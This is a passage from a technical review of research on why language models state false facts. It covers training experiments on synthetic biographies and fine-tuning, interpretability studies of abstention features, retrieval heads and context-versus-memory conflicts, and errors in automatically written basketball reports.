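When a commercial model gets a birthday wrong, outsiders usually can't tell why. The date may have been missing from the training data, the model may have failed to learn it, or the data may have contained the wrong date. Some researchers therefore train models on facts they have chosen or invented, so they know what each model could have learned. The prompts in these studies contain no source documents, so the studies concern factuality, and "hallucination" here means a false statement or a wrong answer.

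### Splicing film records

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested Kalai and Vempala's prediction that errors rise with the singleton rate. They took film facts from IMDb, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. They put a random number of copies of each fact into a pool and drew 10,000 training statements from it. They varied the singleton rate by changing how unequal the numbers of copies were. They then trained bigram models, had each one generate 10,000 statements, and counted those missing from the full list of true facts.

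A bigram model predicts each item only from the one before it. Suppose the training data consists of two records:

- Leonardo DiCaprio, Kate Winslet, *Titanic*, James Cameron, drama, 1997
- Arnold Schwarzenegger, Linda Hamilton, *The Terminator*, James Cameron, action, 1984

"James Cameron" is followed once by "drama" and once by "action", and when the model chooses between them it no longer has access to the title. Half the time it switches records and generates, for example, DiCaprio and Winslet in *Titanic*, a James Cameron action film from 1984. This statement is false, even though every pair of neighbouring items in it comes from a true record.

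As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem allows a 50% share of false statements at a singleton rate of 100% because it subtracts miscalibration, which also grew with the singleton rate. Miao and Kearns did not try to fit exact coefficients because these varied a lot between models and datasets.

The direction of the result agrees with the theory, but the experiment changes more than the singleton rate. A set of 10,000 statements contains 10,000 different facts if each appears once, but at most 5,000 if each appears at least twice, which leaves fewer shared names at which the model can switch records. Unequal repetition also affects the result. In the example, nine copies of the *Titanic* record and one of the *Terminator* record reduce the share of false output from 50% to 18%, because the model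 starts with *Titanic* nine times in ten and continues with it at the same rate. With five copies of each, half of the output is still false, even though the singleton rate is zero.

### Duplicating some examples on purpose

Miao and Kearns used unequal repetition to reduce hallucination. They added one extra count to trained bigram models for every pair of items in a chosen subset of the training statements. Doing this for 312 statements, about 6% of the data, halved hallucination in some cases, but doing it for all of them changed nothing because the extra counts cancelled out.

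The researchers then tried duplication on four older transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots: T5-small, T5-large, GPT2-medium and GPT2-large, all with fewer than a billion weights. They fine-tuned these existing models, meaning they trained them further on a smaller dataset. It contained 10,000 invented biographies, each with a name, birth date, home town, college, major, job title and employer. The models again hallucinated less when the training set had fewer singletons. In T5-small, with a singleton rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%.

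In the GPT-2 models, by contrast, late duplication increased hallucination, while duplication at the start reduced it by 8 to 10%. Duplicating at both stages made little difference in any of the four models. Current chatbots mostly share GPT-2's design, so the smaller effect is more relevant to them.

The 40% figure also comes from free generation, in which the model chooses whom to write about. Miao and Kearns warn that a model can improve on this measure by writing more often about the people in the duplicated biographies. They separately asked for particular facts, such as a named person's birthday. Errors on these questions levelled off after the duplication but kept falling in the run without it. Duplication would therefore not help someone who asks about a specific person or match.

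### Knowledge and confident errors arrive together

Fine-tuned models already have knowledge from earlier training, so to study how a model learns facts from scratch, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained transformers with 44 million weights entirely on synthetic biographies. They adapted a dataset of 100,000 invented people that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li introduced in *Physics of Language Models* (2023). Each person has a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and location, chosen so that no attribute reveals another. The biographies vary in wording, and the tests use sentences that the model has not seen about that person, so a correct answer must come from knowledge of the person rather than from a memorised sentence.

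Training went through three phases. The models first learned how common each value is, such as the share of people who studied statistics. Their performance then stayed flat for a long time, at the level of an ideal guesser who knows these shares but nothing about individuals. The length of this plateau was nearly proportional to the number of people in the data. In the third phase, the models began to connect names with the right attributes.

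Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on people who were not in the training data. During the plateau, the models assigned sensible probabilities to possible answers about these people, much like the calibrated guesser in Kalai and Vempala's theory. Once they began to learn about individuals in the training data, they put too much probability on particular wrong answers about unseen people. Such errors are harder to catch than a spread-out guess, which has a low probability. The models were still less confident about unseen people than about those they had learned, so their probabilities were some guide to which answers to trust.

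When some people appeared much more often than others in the training data, the plateau became shorter, but the models then learned about the rarer people more slowly. Training on a small group first and then on everyone avoided much of this trade-off and left the models with more knowledge overall. Miao and Kearns's skewed datasets may have reduced errors partly by speeding up learning in the same way.

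### Facts that models see and still get wrong

A model can also hallucinate about facts that were in its training data. Hron, Culp and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how often this happens in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024). They trained models of 3 million to 1.6 billion weights on entries from Google's knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact in three parts, such as an album, the relation "track" and a song title. They gave each model the first two parts and checked whether its completion matched any valid third part.

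The smallest training set held about 6.5 million facts. After up to 200 passes through it, the largest model still gave wrong answers for about 5% of the facts it had seen. Always choosing the most probable token lowered this to about 1.5%, but the model then produced fewer of the valid answers when there were several, such as a paper's co-authors. On facts outside the training data, every model was wrong at least half of the time.

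For a model of a given size, adding more facts increased the error rate, as expected from Guo and Li's work on limited storage. The models also needed at least 20 passes through the data to come close to their lowest error rate on the training facts, and training that long eventually made them worse at unseen facts. Developers usually make only one or a few passes.

These numbers don't transfer directly to chatbots. In the experiment, each fact appeared once per pass, always in the same form, and shared little with other facts. On the web, a well-known date appears in many wordings and alongside related facts, which gives a model more chances to learn it. But the experiment shows that including a fact in the training data doesn't ensure a model will reproduce it, even when the data contains no errors.

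### Adding facts by fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune a model into an assistant, the example answers often contain facts the model has not learned. Researchers had long suspected that this teaches models to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked the model each question with ten different prompts, collecting the most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled ones for each prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, which happened for 36% of the questions.

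They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on the test closely followed a linear formula:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the fraction of the fine-tuning dataset made up of known facts that the model had learned to answer, and U is the fraction made up of unknown facts it had learned to answer. Suppose half of the examples are known and half unknown. If training stops when the model has learned all the known ones and none of the unknown ones, the predicted accuracy is 40.6%. If training continues until the model has learned the unknown ones too, the predicted accuracy drops to 36.4%.

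The damage was greatest when all the training examples were unknown. After 50 passes through these examples, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably answered before, compared with 98.4% after 50 passes through reliably known facts. Stopping after 5 to 10 passes, when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, kept accuracy at 95.6% even with unknown examples. Developers normally use far fewer than 50 passes, so the drop to 55.8% is probably larger than they would see in practice.

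The best overall accuracy, 43.6%, came from training on facts that the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others. Training only on the most familiar facts gave lower overall accuracy. Including the less familiar facts seems to have helped the model with other questions that it answered inconsistently.

Zucchet and colleagues found a more severe version of the same effect in their small models. When fine-tuned on new people, the models forgot much of what they had learned about the original people within a few hundred steps, before learning much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped the models recover but didn't prevent the initial forgetting.

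### Forgetting old facts

This damage has two plausible explanations. Learning new facts may overwrite old ones, or training a model to give answers it has no basis for may make it more likely to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for overwriting in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights and in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained the models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they had reliably known. The smallest model's accuracy reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such decline when the training data left out the unknown facts.

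To find the cause, the researchers taught the model which countries various invented places were in. Some places had names that recombined real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After a million such facts, accuracy on real places had dropped by 39 points with the recombined names and by no more than 4 with the codes. The model learned the new facts fully in both conditions, so neither the number of new facts nor practice at answering explains the difference.

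Kaplan and colleagues explain it with a simple model of memory. Each place name has an internal vector k, and each possible answer has a vector u. Training on a new place with answer a changes the score of any answer y for an old place by approximately

η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the size of the training step, ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors point the same way. The last factor is large if the names have similar vectors. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan. The formula correctly predicts the order of the results when names become gradually more code-like, but not the size of the drop.

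Kaplan and colleagues tested a fairly simple remedy. They first trained the model briefly on known facts and saved a copy. During later training, they penalised changes that moved the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. This reduced the drop from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty.

They repeated the test on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by 2.6 points, while fine-tuning with the penalty raised it by 3.1 points. The problem therefore also occurs with realistic training data, but on a smaller scale.

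### Learning to guess

That study tested only questions the model could originally answer, so it could show that the model lost facts, but it wasn't designed to show whether the model had become more willing to guess about things it never knew. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on this in *Stick to What You Know*. They split answers that volunteers had written for a public assistant dataset into individual claims, and had another model write questions about each claim. They counted a claim as known if Qwen 3 4B, a model with 4 billion weights, could answer its questions consistently before fine-tuning.

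They then rewrote the answers so that all, half or none of these factual claims were known, and fine-tuned the model on each version. Every version used the same prompts and included 302 examples of declining to answer. Afterwards they asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people and checked its claims against Wikipedia.

| Known claims in training answers | People the model declined to describe | Claims that Wikipedia supported | Supported share of claims |
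|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of examples of declining, so the unknown claims must have discouraged abstention in some other way. The obvious explanation is that these claims trained the model to state things it couldn't recall. The training answers in the lower rows also contained fewer claims on average, which Becker and colleagues could not control for, but it seems unlikely that this alone would reduce abstentions from 214 to 13.

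Training did as much damage when half the claims were unknown as when all of them were, so the linear relationship that Gekhman and colleagues found doesn't hold in this setting. The cautious model also gave fewer true facts, because it declined so often. In a related comparison, Becker and colleagues found that their model mostly declined to describe subjects that an ordinarily fine-tuned model hallucinated about, though it also declined to describe some well-known ones. Overwriting and guessing probably both contribute to hallucination.

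### Repetition in larger models

Duplication seems to be untested as a remedy for hallucination in models of the size people use. In the nearest large experiment, *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English text. They inserted passages, including invented biographies, up to 256 times each. Models memorised a passage better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the dataset, so a passage that appeared once was harder to recall from a larger dataset. Models could forget passages that appeared only early in training. The repeated text made up less than 0.1% of the data and did not harm the models' general abilities. But Wei and colleagues measured memorisation, and a model that recites the inserted biographies perfectly can still invent details about other people.

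Frequency is also a less reliable guide to what a model learns from natural text than from synthetic data. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a set of models trained on text in which every mention of a person, place or other entity is labelled. How often a fact appeared did not by itself determine whether a model learned or forgot it. When the fact appeared and how the text referred to the entity may also have mattered. Developers also have good reasons to remove duplicates. According to the review of earlier work in *FictionalQA* (2025), repetition helps models recall facts, but too much of it makes them worse, and careful removal of duplicates often improves overall performance.

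Giving facts more weight in training can increase errors. When Guo and Li trained their small networks to put more emphasis on recognising true strings, the networks accepted many more false ones. This is consistent with Miao and Kearns's results, because they emphasised some facts over others, whereas Guo and Li emphasised all facts over falsehoods.

Reducing singletons might also suppress useful guesses along with false ones in fields such as chemistry and genetics, where facts are less arbitrary than birthdays or match scores. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, researchers trained two families of models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and DNA changes with given effects. Models trained on more singletons found more correct answers that dated from after their training data.

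Repetition in training can also affect how a model uses a prompt. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) trained existing models further on sentences about people and institutions, varying only how often each person appeared with each institution. The models were then given two short biographies and a question whose correct answer was one of the two people. The training frequencies shifted which person the models preferred, even though the prompt contained the facts needed to choose correctly.

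## What happens inside a model when it guesses, abstains or copies

Researchers record the numbers inside a model as it processes a prompt and look for patterns that go with guessing, abstaining or copying. They then change those numbers to see whether the output changes. These experiments investigate what the model computes as it answers, which training experiments do not show.

### Layers, heads and features

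A transformer represents each token in the context as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and updates it in a series of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer adds two things to the vector. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and each head weights those tokens differently, so one may draw mostly on the previous word and another on the last name in the text. Its feed-forward block then processes each token separately, and many researchers think these blocks hold most of a model's parametric memory. For token i at layer l, the update is

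xᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + aᵢˡ + mᵢˡ

where a is the output of the attention heads and m that of the feed-forward block. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Because the vector is a running sum, researchers can estimate how much each head or block raises or lowers the logit of a particular token.

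A feature is a direction in this space of vectors that is active for one recognisable kind of text, such as the names of basketball players. Researchers find features by training a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. They can then strengthen or remove a feature while the model runs, which they call steering.

### A default that familiar names switch off

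Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completed the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball" when they were given without chat formatting. When asked the same thing as a chat assistant, it apologised and said it could find no record of such a sportsman. Anthropic's researchers traced this apology through the network in a March 2025 article on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread.

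"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku abstains by default and that a familiar name suppresses this default. Any question in chat format activated a group of "can't answer" features, which made an apology more likely. Unfamiliar names activated these features further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Features that promote the name of a sport then determined the output, and the model answered "Basketball".

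The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. When they activated the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Underspecified".

The same mechanism may explain some invented citations. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It declined when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined for him too. The mechanism seems to respond to the name rather than to the fact in question. A question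 about last night's Lakers score is similar, because the team is familiar but the score is not. Such a shortcut would save memory, which fits Guo and Li's work on limited storage.

This account is based on a few prompts in one model, and some of the interventions failed. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and they conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Their method did not cover what determines how much weight attention heads give each token, which a later article on the Transformer Circuits Thread began to address.

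Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features with a larger set of questions. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Across all four types, some features were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a known-name feature was active on "12 Angry Men" and an unknown-name feature on "20 Angry Men". The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

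The researchers then asked the chat version of the smaller, 2-billion-weight model 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature made the model decline nearly all of them, while removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Strengthening the known-name feature lowered the refusal rate only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

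Ferrando and colleagues also traced how the features might affect recall. In these models, early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token, and later heads move facts about the person or thing from there to where the answer will start. The later heads gave more weight to known names. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced that weight even for famous names, so the feature can interfere with recall as well as prompt a refusal. Pretraining produced the features, since they came from the base model, and post-training seems to have connected them to refusal.

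A correlation would have been much weaker evidence, because obscure names could both activate an unknown-name feature and make the model abstain. When researchers keep the prompt fixed and change only the feature, any change in the output must come from the feature. They also test random directions of the same strength as a control, since any large disturbance might disrupt an answer. Ferrando and colleagues steered with vectors about twice as long as the ones they were modifying, so their experiment shows that a feature can control abstention, but not that it does so at its ordinary strength.

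### Regular relations and easy guesses

Familiarity does not explain why models decline some questions about an unknown subject and answer others. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, looked for the reason in the type of fact. They call a relation linear if a single formula converts the vector s for any subject into roughly the right vector for the answer:

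ô = W s + b

The matrix W and the vector b stay the same for every subject of that relation. The researchers estimated them from three quarters of a set of real facts, and used the remaining facts to measure how much closer the formula came to the true answer's vector, o, than the subject's own vector did:

Δcos = average of [cos(ô, o) − cos(s, o)]

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The relation between a landmark and its country scored 0.94 in one example, and the relation between a company and its chief executive scored 0.62.

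They then asked four models with 7 to 8 billion weights about invented subjects, using 200 subjects for each of 15 relations. Any specific answer counted as a hallucination, because the subjects do not exist. For example, a model placed the made-up star Bolo-03459 in the constellation Scorpius and the fictional Tedoso Hall in the United States. Across relations, the correlation between linearity and the share of questions that a model answered ranged from 0.58 to 0.84.

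We would expect such answers if a model used something like the formula. The formula turns any input into an output, so it would still place a made-up star's vector somewhere among the vectors for constellations. No comparable formula gives the name of a company's chief executive, so a model has to have stored it. A model that hasn't stored the name has no easy candidate and may be more likely to abstain. Results from questions about real subjects gave this idea some support. The more linear the relation, the more often a model's wrong answers were of the right type, such as a real country, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.82. When models answered, they were also correct more often on linear relations, so the regularity that makes guessing easy may also help them learn real facts.

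These results do not prove that linearity causes the inventions, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge. They did not change anything inside the models, and the relations differ in other ways. For example, there are only 88 constellations, while a chief executive could have almost any name, and a short list of options may itself encourage guessing. The researchers' checks suggest that linearity matters beyond this, but cannot fully separate the two effects. With only 15 relations, the correlation of 0.58 also has a wide 95% confidence interval, from about 0.10 to 0.84 by the usual approximation. A more direct test would disrupt the linear map inside a model and count the inventions.

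### Corrective signals that come too late

A model may answer a question even when it has internal signs that the question has no answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ten models of 3 to 14 billion weights, with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. KUQ contains general questions, some of which have no definite answer. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that may look relevant but lack the answer. MuSiQue's questions require several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing a document they need. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue therefore resemble cases where a search has returned the wrong record.

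The researchers measured each model's preference just before its first token. They listed tokens that begin an abstention, such as the start of "Insufficient evidence", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for a prompt x is

Δ(x) = z_c*(x) − z_a*(x)

where z_c* is the highest logit among answering tokens and z_a* the highest among abstaining ones. A margin of zero or more means that the model prefers to answer. In one unanswerable example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the leading answering token about 26 times as probable as the leading abstaining one (e³·²⁵ ≈ 26). The sign of the margin matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

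When one answerable and one unanswerable question were picked at random, the unanswerable one had the lower margin 81% of the time on average, so the models contained information about which questions they could answer. Yet on average 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more, from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. Here a hallucination is any substantive answer to an unanswerable question, and the study does not cover wrong answers to answerable questions.

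Since the final vector is a sum, the margin is too:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + Σ vₖ(x)

Each vₖ is the contribution of one attention head or feed-forward block, and κ collects a few constant terms. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one an adjustable gate and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then applied pressure to open or close all the gates. The components whose gates resisted this pressure form the "circuit", which contained a median of 5.2% of a model's components.

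Components that favour answering were more common in the earlier layers. On unanswerable questions, a model's margin in favour of answering rose through about the first 80% of the layers, whether it eventually answered or abstained. When the model abstained, the margin then dropped sharply below zero. When it answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to reverse the preference for answering. The researchers conclude that signals to abstain are present but arrive late and are too weak.

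Their interventions partly support this. Amplifying the abstention components up to threefold cut wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but even a thousandfold amplification did not eliminate them. Amplifying the answering components tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions. Switching those components off should have made the models more cautious, but it mostly turned abstentions into answers. The answering components therefore seem to help a model distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, not simply push it towards answering.

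The models also abstained on 32% of the questions they could have answered, so they did not simply lean towards guessing in these tests, even if developers' scoring rewards it. Amplifying the abstention components raised that figure to 41.5%, so stronger corrective signals would have replaced some wrong guesses with unnecessary abstentions. A small classifier that used the contributions of the circuit's components separately was right about whether to answer 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and it reduced unnecessary abstentions to 12.7%. The same kind of classifier averaged 69% when it used an equal number of other components. The model evidently loses some of the information about whether it can answer a question when it adds the contributions together.

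### The first words and the rest of the answer

A model that begins with an apology may still answer the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested Qwen3-1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly and 402 wrongly, and declined 147. Every question it declined was about something after its training data ended. It answered all 296 questions about earlier facts, 156 of them wrongly. Whether it declined seems to have depended on signs of a recent date rather than on whether it had learned the fact.

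The model's internal vector just before the first token of its answer predicted whether it would decline or invent something. These predictions were 7.4 percentage points more accurate than predictions from the question's wording alone. The comparison with wording is needed because a classifier trained on a model's internals may only be detecting a year or a topic in the prompt. The gain was 16.3 points in Gemma 2 2B but only 2.2 points in Llama 3.2 3B, where it could be due to chance.

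Kazei then pushed the vector towards declining. This could make Qwen3-1.7B open every reply with typical refusal wording, but only about a third of the replies ended up as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Inserting the opening words without changing the vector worked equally well. In Gemma, 87% of the replies became full refusals after a very strong push, but only 30 to 40% did after a moderate one. Pushing away from declining turned most of Qwen's refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. The direction that Kazei found therefore controls how a reply begins but does not seem to affect the facts behind it.

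Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, counted full abstentions rather than openings. They built pairs of questions that differed only in one detail, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about a fictional novel, *Starlight Reverie*. They averaged the difference between the vectors for the two kinds of question to get a direction, and adding it in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more. Directions from ambiguous questions and from harmful requests partly overlapped with this one, and each affected the other types of abstention. Adding the directions also made the model decline more questions it could have answered. Like Nguyen and colleagues, they found it much easier to make a model more cautious than to make it cautious about the right questions.

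### Heads that copy from the context

When the record is in the prompt, the model can copy the answer instead of recalling or guessing it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified the attention heads that do much of this work and named them retrieval heads. (Despite the name, they have nothing to do with the search step in retrieval-augmented generation.) The researchers hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model about it. They counted a head as copying a token if the head gave its greatest weight to that token in the hidden sentence and the model then generated the same token. A head's score is

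retrieval score = tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied / all tokens in that sentence

Only about 3 to 6% of attention heads scored above 0.1 in models from four families. Chat models used largely the same heads as the base models they came from, so pretraining had already produced these heads.

One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. When the researchers disabled some of the retrieval heads, the model recalled the sandwich but left out the park. When they disabled all of them, it recommended visiting the Golden Gate Bridge, a sensible suggestion that was not in the text. Disabling the same number of other heads did little harm. In a more realistic test, Mistral 7B answered questions about recent news articles, and disabling retrieval heads lowered its score by up to 23.1%. Disabling them made little difference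 on exam questions that the model answered directly from memory.

Models with all their heads intact also made errors. When they invented an answer, their retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt, which carried no relevant information. When they copied the wrong passage, the heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the prompt. A model that reports the score from the wrong row of a match log may be failing in the same way, although this experiment did not use tables.

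Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, replicated the central result with a stricter test. The hidden sentence contained a passphrase of five random characters, which no model could have memorised. In OLMo-2-7B, disabling 87 retrieval heads reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 random heads had no effect. A Qwen model showed the same contrast. This is strong causal evidence that the models need these heads to use a record in their prompt.

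The group's membership is less certain. When Bayram used a different detection method, the two methods shared only 22% of the heads they selected in Qwen and 47% in OLMo. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) also cautions that a score based on exact copying can miss heads that help a model paraphrase or reason about a text. A summary needs both kinds of head. For example, a model that turns "Lakers 107, Celtics 103" into "a four-point win" has to find two numbers without repeating either.

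The same heads may also help a model keep track of information during a long answer. In *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), models with disabled retrieval heads left out names, broke formatting instructions and lost track of their own reasoning. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports a related result for Qwen and Gemma models working through the items in a long text. Disabling the heads that found the next item hurt performance more than disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers.

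### When the context contradicts memory

Copying is harder to study when the model also has an answer in memory, because its output could come from either source. A common test states something false and then asks about it, as in "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment of this kind on 31 models with up to 32 billion weights. It used 47,299 prompts about capitals and smaller sets about five other relations.

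On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time. Larger models gave memorised answers more often, with a correlation of 0.53 between size and memorised answers across all six relations. This is partly because GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the context, so they had no memorised answer to compete with it. But nearly all models above about a billion weights could name most capitals and official languages, so in those tests memory did compete with the context.

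Small changes to the prompt often affected the answer more than model size did. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points. A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false claim made every model follow the context more, by a median of 19 percentage points. In all the model families, the scores of the memorised answer and the answer in the context separated clearly only in the second half of the layers.

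Researchers have tried to find the attention heads that determine whether a model recalls a fact or copies a false statement from its prompt. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated a study that used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". In GPT-2 small, making two heads give five times as much weight to the false answer raised the share of true completions from 5% to 46%. This happened because these heads suppress the token they give weight to, which weakens copying. They don't supply the true answer themselves.

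The effect was much weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, where similar changes raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Even in GPT-2, rewriting the second sentence as a question had about the same effect as altering the heads, which suggests that the repeated wording encouraged copying. Altering the heads also worked best for products whose names contain the answer, such as the Honda Aviator. Dotsinski and colleagues largely reproduced the original results, but found them specific to the models and prompts used.

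Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that removing the same head can favour the context in one test and memory in another. They switched off heads in Gemma-2b one at a time and picked the four whose removal most favoured the context when it contained a single false sentence. When a full paragraph supported the false claim, removing two of those four favoured memory instead. In the paragraph test, switching off the three most helpful heads raised the probability of the true answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off the top ten raised it only to 0.14. A head's contribution depends on what earlier layers have added to the vector, so a label such as "context head" holds only for the conditions of the test.

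These experiments use false statements, and grounding normally supplies true ones, but the same competition could lead a model to misread a correct record. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) summarises work by Sun and colleagues that points to two causes of such errors: copying heads fail to retain the supplied text, and feed-forward blocks overwrite it with facts from memory. If so, a model is most likely to misread a record that contradicts something well known, such as one naming a new chief executive at a famous company. A model has no memorised score for last night's game, so the main risk there is that it copies the wrong number.

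### From small models to large ones

Outsiders can examine a model's internals only if its weights are public, and most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights. Some of the patterns also appear in larger models. Wu and colleagues found retrieval heads in a 34-billion-weight model and in one that routes each token through different sub-networks. Nguyen and colleagues located the circuit in models of 27 and 35 billion weights, where their classifier was 6.3 points more accurate than the margin. Lu and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.58 between linearity and invention in a model of 123 billion weights, which again does not show that one causes the other. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, though it was not one of Anthropic's largest even at the time.

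The largest models therefore seem likely to have copying heads and familiarity signals too, since models from unrelated developers all have them. The strength of the effects is harder to predict. Steering had less effect in the larger Gemma model than in the smaller one, and Llama 3.1 8B lacked the few decisive heads that researchers found in GPT-2. Fouilhé and colleagues found that post-training made Qwen3 models rely more on the context and one version of Ministral rely more on memory, so size alone does not determine the balance between the two.

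Current models also often write out long reasoning before they answer, but many of these measurements stop at the first token. Itai and colleagues found that steering affected Qwen3-4B's abstention almost the same way with reasoning on or off. Reasoning may matter more for copying. When Wu and colleagues disabled retrieval heads in Mistral 7B, its performance on problems fell sharply when it reasoned step by step, because it could no longer refer back to the details of the question.

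## Summaries written from structured data

A model that summarises a match log has the log in its context, so most of its mistakes come from misreading it. In a copying error, the log states a value and the model writes a different one, such as another player's points. In a calculation error, the model gets a value wrong that it had to work out from the log, such as a half-time score from a list of baskets. Researchers have tested whether the form of the data affects these errors, and whether having an ordinary program do the calculations first helps.

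### Basketball reports before chatbots

By 2017, researchers were training neural networks to write basketball reports from box scores, which are tables of each player's and team's statistics. Thomson and Reiter (2021) ran a contest, described in *Generation Challenges*, to find methods of detecting factual errors in such reports. They first had three annotators check reports from three systems by hand. In the 60 reports that contestants received as training material, the annotators marked 474 wrong numbers, 317 wrong names and 334 wrong words. With statements that were true but misleading in context and a few other errors included, the reports averaged about 20 errors each. The annotators compared the reports with what happened in the games, not just with the data the systems had received, so these counts measure factuality.

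Copying and calculation errors were both common among the wrong numbers, though Thomson and Reiter don't count them separately. Some wrong words also came from failed calculations. For example, the systems misused the term "double-double" 23 times. It means that a player reached ten in exactly two of five statistics, which a program could check in a few lines.

Many of the wrong names had a different cause. The reports usually ended with a sentence about the team's next game, which the box scores didn't cover. The systems guessed the opponent and the day of the week, and were usually wrong. Days of the week alone accounted for 128 errors. The systems had presumably learned this ending from human-written reports, much as fine-tuning on unknown facts trains a model to state things it can't recall. A better layout of the data would not have prevented these errors, because the information was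 missing.

The split between number errors and name errors partly depends on the annotators' convention of choosing the correction that needed the fewest changes. Suppose a system reads the wrong player's row and credits Lou Williams with Solomon Hill's 30 points, six rebounds and seven assists. Correcting the name takes one change instead of three, so the three false statistics could count as a single error.

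### Thirty games in three formats

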